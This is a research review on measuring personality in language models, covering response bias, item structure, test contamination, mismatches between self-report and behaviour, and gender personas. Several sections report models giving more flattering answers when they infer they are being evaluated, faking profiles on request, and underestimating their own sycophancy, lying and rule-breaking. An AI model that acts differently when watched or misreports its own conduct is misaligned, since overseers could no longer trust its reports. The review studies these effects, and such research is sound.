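They also found the agreement bias that later work confirmed on a larger scale. On another questionnaire, their index of this bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero in about a million people. The index is twice the bias estimate in the formula above, so the models answered 0.3 to 0.75 points too high on every item. GPT-4's bias was high, but 11% of people had a larger one.

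*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared the answers of 365 people on a 60-item test of the six HEXACO traits with those from about 400 runs each of three GPT models. The people's answers roughly followed the expected structure. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, so these models' answers depended more on how an item was worded than on what it was about.

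The same study shows that plain scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on "sadistic cruelty", which could alarm a safety team. But the runs in which it scored higher on cruelty also tended to be those in which it scored higher on honesty and humility (a correlation of .40, compared with −.33 in people), a pattern that fits no sensible description of a character.

However, neither experiment was likely to reveal the five or six traits, because factor analysis can find five dimensions only if the respondents differ on five dimensions. The 2023 study described its personas by their hobbies and jobs, such as a vegan who does yoga and works in marketing, and such details indicate little about neuroticism. Peereboom and colleagues used no personas and varied only the temperature, so the differences between runs were mostly chance. Human answers don't meet the strictest standards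 either. On a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least .95, the full five-factor model scored .58 for GPT-4's answers and only .71 for a human comparison sample.

In a much larger study, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) used differences between models instead. They first checked five Big Five questionnaires for content validity. The original human items failed, but items adapted for language models could pass. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92, compared with an average of .19 among the Berkeley students.

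The 3% means that a researcher who knows which model is answering still knows very little about its score. The 81 to 90% reported by Meyer and colleagues means that even the small differences between models mostly reflect bias. Together, these figures make it unlikely that each model has its own Big Five profile.

Post-training probably helps explain why the traits merge. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that training had moved the scores towards the socially desirable end. If some models have had more of this training than others, or have responded to it more strongly, they will score higher on several desirable traits at once. The four traits would then form a single scale of how socially desirable a model's answers are.

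Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues looked for such a dimension across 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to well-being in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). One component explained 47.1% of the variation between 50 models, and the next explained only 12%. The researchers call the first component the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have human experiences. Models at one end endorsed more statements about feelings and bodily sensations than models at the other.

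To test this reading, they also told the models to answer as a typical human. The models then disagreed less with each other on items about mental images, inner speech and empathy, presumably because they no longer had to take a position on their own inner life. A score built from the items on which disagreement fell correlated at .86 with the Pinocchio dimension. Three psychology students also rated about 300 items without seeing any model's answers. Items about inner life tended toward the "human" end, and socially desirable items toward the opposite end. However, the ratings explained only 22% of the differences between items.

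Two models from the same company can score very differently on this measure. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, a gap of almost two thirds of the whole range (−10.34 to 8.05). On a personality test, this gap would look like a difference in character, but it may partly reflect how the models answer questions about being a machine.

This could also account for some of the response bias. A model that denies having feelings will disagree with both "Worries a lot" and "Is relaxed, handles stress well", and the formulas will count this as a bias towards disagreement. Neither team tested the connection. This explanation doesn't cover why models favour one option in a lottery, but it would help explain why the bias on personality tests goes in both directions.

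### The flattering profile

Salecha and colleagues (2024) found social desirability bias in models' answers to Big Five tests. Models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 moved their answers towards desirable traits when they could infer that they were being evaluated, and the effect was larger in more recent models.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average BFI scores for three OpenAI models over 20 runs and for humans. The last column of the table adds the lowest and highest scores a respondent could get by giving the same answer to every item.

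| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People | Range for one constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 | 1.8–4.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 | 2.8–3.2 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 | 2.8–3.2 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 | 2.5–3.5 |

Thirteen of the fifteen model scores lie outside the range in the last column, so a fixed habit of agreeing or disagreeing could not have produced them. These models were therefore responding to the content of the items. GPT-5's self-reported conscientiousness is about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average. The three models' scores are close to each other on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) had already called the profiles of six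 early models "surprisingly homogeneous".

This helps reconcile the scores with the variance figures. Well-known assistants seem to have a real and repeatable way of describing themselves, but they largely share it, so a questionnaire can pick up the common profile and still fail to tell the assistants apart.

It is less clear whether the profile should be called a bias. A self-report is biased if it differs from the truth, and companies train assistants to be careful, calm and polite, so an assistant that calls itself conscientious may be describing itself accurately. The shift that Salecha and colleagues observed is better evidence of bias, because the same model answered differently when it had hints that it was being evaluated.

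Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, turned this idea into a measurement. They created 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models play each of them, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Every persona took the test twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. The size of the effect is the average change in a trait score divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas:

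$$d_z = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{SD_\Delta}$$

If scores rise by 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, then $d_z$ is the first number divided by the second, or 2. On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted every trait in the flattering direction, about as much as people do when told to fake a test.

Their remedy is to make models choose between equally flattering statements, so that a model can't improve its image through its choice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of 98 statements from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked the ratings against human norms. They then formed 30 pairs, each combining statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. For example, a model might have to decide whether a persona is better described as imaginative or as organised, and by how much.

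Okada and colleagues scored the test with a statistical model that treats each choice as the difference between two underlying strengths and estimates all five traits from the choices. Counting choices would be a bad way to score such a test, because each point for one trait takes a point away from another, so every respondent gets the same total.

The paired format greatly reduced the shift in most models. It also recovered the personas' assigned profiles less accurately, although for most models the correlation with the true profile stayed at .50 or higher. Part of this loss may occur because 30 comparisons contain less information than 60 ratings. The study also tested faking on request, which is partly a test of obedience. A format that reduces faking on request will not necessarily stop models from giving flattering answers when they haven't been told to.

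### What models already know about the tests

Personality questionnaires are widely available online, along with their scoring keys and thousands of papers that discuss typical results, so a model's training data may have included the test it is given. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models on four questionnaires, including the BFI.

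The models showed little word-for-word recall. When the researchers asked for an item by its number, the models mostly paraphrased or refused. When one key word in an item was blanked out, the models supplied it 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models were nearly perfect at naming the trait that an item measures (an average F1 score of 0.95). GPT-5 also applied the scoring rules, including those for reverse-keyed items, with an average error of 0.02 points.

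Finally, the researchers named a score and asked the models for the answer that would produce it. The average error was 0.44 points across all models and about 0.1 for GPT-5. On a five-point scale with targets of 1, 3 and 5, a model that always answered 3 would miss by 1.33 points on average.

Contamination explains only part of this, since a model can match most items to their traits from the meaning of the words, and a capable one can work out a scoring rule that wasn't in its training data. The blanked-out words are better evidence of memorization, although a model good at guessing would get some of them right. Whether a model has memorized the test or worked out what it measures makes little difference to how the scores should be interpreted. In both cases it can produce whatever profile the situation seems to call for, so a researcher can't assume that its answers are unaffected by information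 about the test.

New or reworded items help with the first problem but not much with the second. Peereboom and colleagues included a questionnaire about dark traits that was published after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. The two models' answers to its items were too weakly correlated for a factor analysis. This would fit the idea that familiarity with older tests helps produce the structure found in answers to them, but the models also gave very uniform answers, which could explain the failure just as well.

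### Why personas give better results

The studies that find good measurement properties mostly look at personas. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that persona prompts made models' self-reports more consistent across conversations. Serapio-García and colleagues obtained alphas of up to .98 by having one model answer under many different prompts.

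Response bias can't explain alphas as high as .95. The IPIP-NEO scales have nearly equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items, and on a balanced scale a pure bias pushes alpha towards zero or below. To reach .95, a model must agree with "talkative" items and disagree with "quiet" ones under some prompts, and do the reverse under others. PaLM, the base model whose alphas fell as low as −.55, looks much more like a case of bias.

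A model's answers can also separate into the five traits. Zhang and Ma grouped the BFI answers of digital twins by which items varied together, and repeated this on many random resamples of the data. Items such as "Is talkative" and "Is reserved" were in the same group in practically every resample, and the groups matched the five traits in several recent models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Unlike a persona such as the vegan who does yoga, a digital twin comes with information about a real person, so there are differences in personality for the test to measure.

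However, the trait differences in these experiments come from the prompt, so good results show only that the model applied its description consistently. This is a useful form of validity for checking whether a character came out as intended. Good structure also doesn't guarantee realistic respondents, since the twins' answers were more tightly organised than people's. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-generated answers with those of 111 Italian students and likewise advise against relying on synthetic samples yet.

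Some 2026 papers claim validity more broadly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *AI Psychometrics*, report that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 generally met the standards for convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. But the questionnaire was about shopping recommendations, and all 13 of its items are forward-keyed, so a general tendency to agree would look like a coherent attitude. To produce variation, the team gave the first question a random answer and had the model answer each later question with all the earlier questions and answers in view. This makes the problem worse, because a model that stays consistent with a random 7 will give more high answers, and the items will correlate whether or not an attitude lies behind them.

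Another common argument is that models have reproducible profiles that differ significantly from each other. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* calls this the most robust finding in its field. It may well be true, but bias alone could explain it. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, at least within one type of test, and models with different stable biases will produce stable and significantly different profiles.

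The claim that a persona's score follows its assigned trait is therefore well supported, especially on a balanced questionnaire. So is the more modest claim that popular assistants describe themselves as open, agreeable, conscientious and calm. A ranking of assistants from most to least extraverted is much weaker evidence of anything. It would be convincing only if forward-keyed items, reverse-keyed items and a format that makes self-flattering answers difficult all produced the same ranking. Few published rankings have passed such a test.

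Models may have lasting characteristics even if human questionnaires give poor results, because the Big Five summarise how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) started from 240 items written for language models and found five dimensions, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. The dimensions reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, and mostly reappeared when they left out one developer's models at a time. None correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

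Even this questionnaire has a serious weakness. Some of its items ask a model directly about a tendency, and others describe a situation and ask what the model would do. If both kinds of item measured the same characteristic, they should rank the 25 models similarly, but the average correlation between the two rankings was −.07.

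## Do a model's answers about itself predict what it does?

A personality score is useful mainly if it helps to predict behaviour outside the questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve post-trained models two questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from psychology experiments, and found almost no connection between the models' answers and their behaviour. Researchers have since tested two reasonable objections, that the Big Five are too broad to predict single acts and that human traits are the wrong terms for describing models, and still found most of the mismatch between answers and behaviour.

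### Questionnaires against tasks

The questionnaires were the 44-item BFI and one about self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. In the risk-taking task, each model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with a reward for good cards and a penalty for bad ones. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the score was how often it switched. The other tasks measured stereotyped word associations and honesty, meaning whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review.

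Research on people suggests whether each trait should increase or decrease each behaviour. For example, people with more self-control take fewer risks, and agreeable people conform more. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times per test with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds, and checked whether its trait scores and its behaviour were related across runs. About 24% of the possible links were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

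This part of the study is weaker than it looks, because runs of the same model differ only through chance and small changes to the prompt. The model's agreeableness hardly varies between runs, so there is little variation that could predict differences in its behaviour.

The persona experiment avoids this problem because a persona prompt can change a trait a lot. The researchers told the models to be agreeable, then used a regression to test how well a score predicted whether the persona was present. A score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of a persona by $e^\beta$. For self-reported agreeableness, $\beta$ was 3.95, so the odds rose about 52-fold. For sycophancy it was 0.03, a 3% increase. The result varied somewhat with the style of the persona prompt, and the highest of the three coefficients for sycophancy was 0.32, or 38% higher odds. A persona with strong self-regulation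 had no significant effect on risk-taking in any style.

Personas did show their traits in stories and social media posts. The difference may be that a story gives a model room to sound agreeable in every sentence, while each of these tasks ends in a choice, such as a number of cards. Agreeableness also differs from sycophancy, since a kind and polite character could still keep its opinion about a moral dilemma. The experiment shows that a persona's self-description doesn't reliably carry over to these two behaviours, but leaves open whether it affects others.

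### Are broad traits a fair test?

The Big Five predict single acts weakly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues, who include the whole team behind *The Personality Illusion*, report that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour is no more than about .20 in most human research, so the trait explains at most about 4% of the variation in that behaviour. An extravert will go to more parties than an introvert over a year, but knowing that someone is an extravert doesn't help much in predicting whether they will go to one on a particular night.

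Psychologists predict behaviour better by asking about the specific act than by asking about general traits. The theory of planned behaviour holds that people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intentions, which lead to behaviour. In people, intentions and behaviour correlate at about .47. For the card task, an item might ask a model whether it intends to flip cards carefully in this game, whereas a Big Five item asks whether it is cautious in general.

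Kocielnik and colleagues tested how well questions about intentions and related attitudes, and questions about Big Five traits, predicted the behaviour of 11 models on tasks covering risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and stereotyped associations. At first they put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, without asking the model to be consistent. On the three voluntary tasks, intentions and related attitudes correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, close to the human figure. For the best Big Five trait on each of these tasks, the correlation was only .06 to .07.

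The average of .40 excludes the stereotyping task, which measures automatic associations that the theory isn't meant to predict. The correlation on that task was −.59, so models tended to express a stronger intention to avoid bias in the runs where their associations were more stereotyped. Including the task lowers the average to .25. The correlation also varied widely between models, from .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

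In this study, the Big Five predicted models' behaviour even more weakly than they predict people's. The researchers tested 88 combinations of model, task and trait, with about 54 runs for each, and found only one significant correlation in the expected direction. If the true correlation were .20, there should have been about 27, and even a correlation of .10 should have produced about nine.

However, the comparison gives the intention questions an advantage. They came in two opposing versions for each task, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, so the answers could be expected to differ between runs. The BFI was the same every time, so a model's scores on it may have varied too little to predict anything.

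### When a model can see its earlier answer

A model's answers about itself can correlate with its behaviour later in the same conversation even if it has no lasting disposition, because the questionnaire itself may cause the behaviour. Suppose a model has just said that it intends to defer to others when it is unsure. That statement is now part of the text it is continuing. It would be odd for a character who said this to then refuse to defer, so the most likely continuation is that the model defers. The question can have the same effect as the answer, because models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it.

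To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation, with the same settings but no record of the questionnaire. The last two columns of the table show how well a model's self-reports matched between the two arrangements, and how well its behaviour did.

| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
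|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but their behaviour in the new conversation was unrelated to their behaviour in the old one. Stereotyped associations hardly changed, probably because training had fixed them too firmly for a few lines of conversation to undo. The link for honesty mostly remained, but Kocielnik and colleagues consider this result provisional because the two versions of the honesty questions weren't true opposites and they couldn't run one of their checks.

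With all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the one model that had done well in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14, so its earlier result is a poor reason to trust what it says about itself.

Assigning characters didn't help the models' self-reports predict their behaviour. With 30 detailed personas, self-reports became more stable across conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation between self-report and behaviour rose only to .09 for sycophancy, and it fell from .53 to .38 for honesty. No model that had lost that correlation regained it.

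A company that wants to know how its chatbot will behave should give it the questionnaire in one conversation and test its behavior in another, because most users will never see a conversation that begins with a questionnaire.

### Are human traits the wrong vocabulary?

A model might describe itself inaccurately when asked about parties and worries, but accurately when asked whether it refuses too many requests or adds too many disclaimers. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The questionnaire had 300 items describing things that language models do, such as giving more background than the user asked for, and each model answered every item 30 times.

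To check whether the five dimensions found in the models' answers about themselves also appeared in their behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could draw out the relevant behaviours but didn't require them. One asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that left room for strong opinions. Each of the 25 models answered every request five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, about a dozen per model, and three AI judges rated all 2,500.

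| Dimension | What a high scorer does | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .53 |

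The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was .09, compared with .51 between human ratings and AI judges' ratings. People and AI judges evidently noticed differences between the models that the models' own answers did not reflect.

Unreliable ratings limit how high a correlation can be, roughly to the square root of the ratings' reliability. For guardedness, that limit was √.62 = .79, and the correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was far below it, at −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

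For verbosity the ceiling was √.31 = .56, so a correlation of .40 is about 71% of the maximum. This is the study's strongest evidence for self-report, but it is uncertain. With only 25 models, the plausible range runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). If the self-reports reflect anything, it seems to be a tendency to add unrequested extras rather than answer length.

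On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain the agreement with the judges. Perhaps models share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like and use it both to describe themselves and to judge others. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one dimension and one statistical test. But many persona experiments rely on AI judges, and a researcher who used them to validate self-reports could mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

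### Choices, generated answers and real work

Another option is to give models everyday decisions instead of asking them to describe themselves. Lee and colleagues did this with TRAIT, an 8,000-question test. They took 71 questionnaire items from the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 descriptions, and wrote five situations for each.

For example, the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a question from someone who walks to clear their mind and finds that bringing friends makes the walk sociable instead of peaceful. Two of the four possible answers recommend something solitary, and the other two recommend something social. The score is the probability that the model gives to the social answers, averaged over two orders of the options.

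The change of format reduced some practical problems. Eight models refused to answer 54% of BFI questions when they could reply freely, but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 62% of BFI answers and 34% of TRAIT answers. TRAIT was no less sensitive to rewording, at about 25% compared with 23% for the BFI.

Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about how post-training affects a model's openness. In Han and colleagues' questionnaires, post-trained models described themselves as more open than base models did, by about 1.5 standard deviations. In TRAIT, post-trained models chose the open answers less often than base models did (56.3 against 67.8 on a scale of 0 to 100). The two studies used partly different models, but TRAIT also found that the score of a single model, Llama 2 7B, fell by 8.2 points after instruction tuning.

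Results also varied from one situation to the next. For agreeableness, the models split their choices three to two across the five versions of a description in 52% of cases, compared with 62.5% expected from coin tosses. Lee and colleagues note that people adapt to circumstances too, but one agreeable answer still predicts the next poorly. Most of these choices are advice to someone else, and a person who recommends a quiet walk to a tired friend isn't necessarily an introvert.

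Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, another version of the study that disguised the BFI items, looked instead at which replies a model was likely to write. They used 104 real questions from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and had taken a short Big Five test. If agreement with a reply correlated with a trait at more than .3 in either direction, the reply was tagged with that trait. A model's score for a trait is the average log-probability it gives to the $n$ replies tagged with that trait, where $a_i$ is a reply and $q_i$ is the question it answers:

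$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid q_i)$$

In eight open models, the order of the five traits on the BFI correlated at .77 with their order on a ten-item version of the same test, but at only .26 with their order in the replies the models were likely to give. For individual models, the correlation with the replies ranged from −.50 to .90. Such a range isn't surprising with only five traits, because a random order would reach .90 or more about once in 24 tries. The trait an item measures explained about half of the variation in answers to the BFI but only about 2% of the variation in the replies, no more than grouping the items at random would.

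The low agreement may be partly due to a noisy measure. The formula doesn't correct for length, and every additional word lowers a reply's log-probability, so a long agreeable reply can score below a short disagreeable one regardless of the model's character. The tags are also indirect, since a reply that agreeable people endorse isn't necessarily an agreeable reply.

Song and colleagues' persona test has the same limitation, but its result fits Han and colleagues' findings. It assigned demographic personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person, and measured values instead of the Big Five. On a 40-item questionnaire, the personas' values shifted in the same direction as real group differences in 62 of 80 comparisons, although the shifts were about three times too large. In the likely replies, the direction was right in 40 of 80 comparisons, the same as guessing.

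Unlike these two tests, the experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. These choices are closer to what economists call revealed preferences.

The largest behavioural study, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), uses public records of AI agents doing jobs such as programming and research instead of special tests. Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 of these records and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They measured 318 features of what the agents did and how they wrote, and corrected for the task and for the software that ran the agent. They kept only the features that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models.

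Seventy-nine features passed and formed six dimensions. For example, a planful agent states its next step almost every time, and an energetic one narrates its checks with remarks like "Great". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful models and GPT-5.1 among the least. Models therefore have habits that persist across tasks, which makes it harder to explain the gap between what they say about themselves and what they do by a lack of consistent habits.

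The models' Big Five self-reports didn't capture these habits. Extraversion correlated at .07 with the energetic dimension, and conscientiousness at .12 with planfulness. Across all pairs of traits and dimensions, the correlations averaged .11 in size. The paper's p-values imply that this comparison included about 65 models, and with that many, unrelated measures would average about .10 by chance. Zhao and colleagues give .30 as the usual correlation between traits and matching behaviour in people, somewhat higher than Kocielnik and colleagues' figure.

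### Is the description about the model at all?

A model could predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. If it is a fairly typical AI assistant, a description of how AI assistants usually behave will also fit it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated these two explanations using 12 models and nine tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools.

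The sycophancy test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. The model then estimated its own rate for each subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for all of them.

Across the nine tests, the models' predictions from a short description correlated with their actual behaviour at .04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to .24. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour just as well (.28). The average of the other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor (.35), and the average of the other models' actual behaviour was the best (.53).

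Asking a model about itself mostly made the answer more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models given only the description estimated rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the data don't rule out a small improvement.

Some of these tests were poorly suited to detecting self-knowledge. On a test of factual questions, the models mostly did poorly on the same subjects, so only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. But on tests in which agents had to follow a company's policies, most of the variation was specific to the model, and self-prediction was still weak.

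### Which measurement supports which claim

A questionnaire can show that a model has understood a persona prompt and can describe the character consistently. Showing that the character will resist pressure, take fewer risks or refuse a dangerous request requires testing that behaviour in a fresh conversation. Asking the model about a specific intention can sometimes replace the test, but only after someone has shown that the answers predict that behaviour in that model, as they seem to for honesty in a few models.

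Scenario tests such as TRAIT support claims about what a model recommends or selects from a list. The best evidence for claims about its working habits is a large set of records from different tasks, because behavior in a single task may reflect the demands of that task rather than the model's habits.

Human readers have to judge whether a chatbot comes across as cautious or warm, and most studies collect too few ratings for a reliable answer. Contreras had a median of 37 human ratings per model, which gave a reliability of .62 for guardedness and .31 for verbosity. By the standard formula for how reliability rises as similar ratings are added, reaching .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and about 330 for verbosity.

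## Does telling a model it is a man or a woman change its personality?

Describing a persona as "introverted" largely decides how it should answer the extraversion items on a personality test, but "You are a woman" doesn't decide any of the answers. If a model's female and male personas score differently, the difference must come from the model and reflect accurate descriptions of people, stereotypes, or both. Working out which requires knowing how much real women and men differ.

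### The human gaps

*Revisiting Gender Differences in Personality* (Rammstedt et al., 2025) compared the self-reports of men and women in nationally representative samples totaling 143,313 adults from 27 countries. Women scored higher on neuroticism (d = 0.40) and agreeableness (d = 0.35). They scored higher on every measured facet of both traits, most clearly on anxiety and compassion. The gaps in openness and conscientiousness were smaller, and there was no significant gap in extraversion.

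Differences of this size leave the two groups largely mixed together. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the share of the curves that overlaps is

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. The overlap is 84% for neuroticism and 86% for agreeableness. In a randomly chosen pair of one woman and one man, the woman will have the higher neuroticism score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

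Small gaps on several traits can add up. Psychologists combine them with a measure called Mahalanobis $D$:

$$D = \sqrt{\mathbf{d}^{\top} R^{-1}\, \mathbf{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the list of gaps and $R$ contains the correlations between the traits. For uncorrelated traits, $D$ is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so gaps of 0.40 and 0.35 give a $D$ of 0.53. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter reports a $D$ of 0.67 for all five traits in the 27-country data. At that value, the distributions for men and women still overlap by about 74%, and guessing a person's gender from the five scores would be right about 63% of the time.

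Some psychologists think personality differences between men and women are much larger than the Big Five suggest. In *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012) analysed the narrower traits of the 16PF questionnaire in 10,261 Americans. They estimated the underlying traits statistically instead of using raw scores, and got a $D$ of 2.71. They report an overlap of only 10%, while the formula above gives 18%, because they divide the shared area by the total area the two curves cover. Their result is consistent with the small gaps on single traits, because adding traits usually raises $D$ and never lowers it. Persona studies generally score one trait at a time, so the single-trait gaps are a fairer benchmark for them.

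The gaps also vary between countries, so there is no single correct gap for a model to reproduce. In all 22 countries covered by *Personality traits across countries*, women scored higher on neuroticism (by 0.10 to 0.54) and agreeableness (by 0.22 to 0.68). Rammstedt and colleagues found larger gaps in more individualistic countries. Several studies reviewed in *Linking gender differences with gender equality* also found larger gaps in countries with more gender equality. The agreeableness gap seems to widen mainly because men in more equal countries describe themselves as less agreeable, but researchers haven't found that equality affects the neuroticism gap.

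The common stereotype of women as warmer and more anxious than men matches the direction of the two largest gaps in the human data. A female persona that scores higher on neuroticism could therefore reflect either accuracy or stereotyping. The size of the gap is more informative than its direction, because a stereotype describes a typical woman and a typical man, whereas the human data describe two groups that mostly overlap. The human data may also contain some stereotyping, since people may describe themselves partly as they think a woman or a man should be.

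### Ten personas for each personality, five of each gender

The first version of *PersonaLLM*, from May 2023, tested whether a gender role affects a persona's behaviour beyond the effect of its assigned personality. Jiang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. As in the 2024 study, they created ten personas for each of the 32 combinations of traits, but here five were female and five male, giving 160 of each gender. Every persona completed the BFI and then wrote an 800-word story about its childhood, with its test answers still in the prompt.

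The assigned traits had large effects on the test scores and also changed the writing, but gender changed very little. Only two LIWC word categories, culture and technology, differed significantly between the female and male personas.

These may be a single difference. In the 2022 version of LIWC's dictionary, technology is a subcategory of culture, so a word such as "computer" counts towards both. If personas of one gender mentioned computers more often, that alone could produce both results.

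### How much the missing differences prove

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-3.5 wrote women and men in nearly the same way. But the study was too small to rule out modest differences. With $n$ stories per gender, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold is roughly

$$d_{\min} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 160 stories per gender, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.31 standard deviations in a given category. It would have missed a difference of 0.2 more often than not, and would have needed about 390 stories per gender to detect one reliably. It would have detected a difference of 0.4, the size of the human gap in neuroticism, about 95% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore evidence against large gender differences in word use, at least in the categories that LIWC measures.

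The two positive findings are also weak. With samples of this size, even a small difference is significant if d is above about 0.22. If the researchers tested some 80 categories, about four would reach significance by chance even if gender had no effect, which is more than the two they found. Correcting for 80 tests would raise the threshold to a d of about 0.38.

The questionnaire could have provided a far more sensitive test. If women and men differ by 0.4 standard deviations on neuroticism, and a standard deviation among people is 0.8 points, the gap is 0.32 points. Personas with the same assigned level of neuroticism vary much less than people do. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, that gap is a d of 0.64, which a study with 160 personas of each gender would almost certainly detect. But the 2023 abstract reports no comparison of test scores by gender. In their conference talk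 that July, Jiang and colleagues reported gender results only for writing and listed non-binary personas as a future direction. The 2024 version of the study dropped gender altogether.

Even that comparison might have shown no gender difference, because a persona told to be neurotic may already score close to 5, which leaves a female persona little room to score higher than a male one.

### Was there too much else in the prompt?

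When a persona started its story, the prompt already contained its gender, five personality descriptions and 44 test answers. The gender may have had little influence next to so much direct information about the persona's personality.

Some evidence suggests that the size of the gender gap in a persona study depends partly on how much the prompt emphasizes gender. *Diverse, but Divisive* (2024) compared real and simulated opinions about the harms of misinformation. One prompt stressed the simulated person's gender, and another mentioned it only once, at the beginning. The first tended to exaggerate the differences between women and men. The second came closer to the human differences on most topics, including abortion and health, but not on LGBTQ issues. The researchers suspect that the repeated emphasis caused the exaggeration, although the prompts may have differed in other ways.

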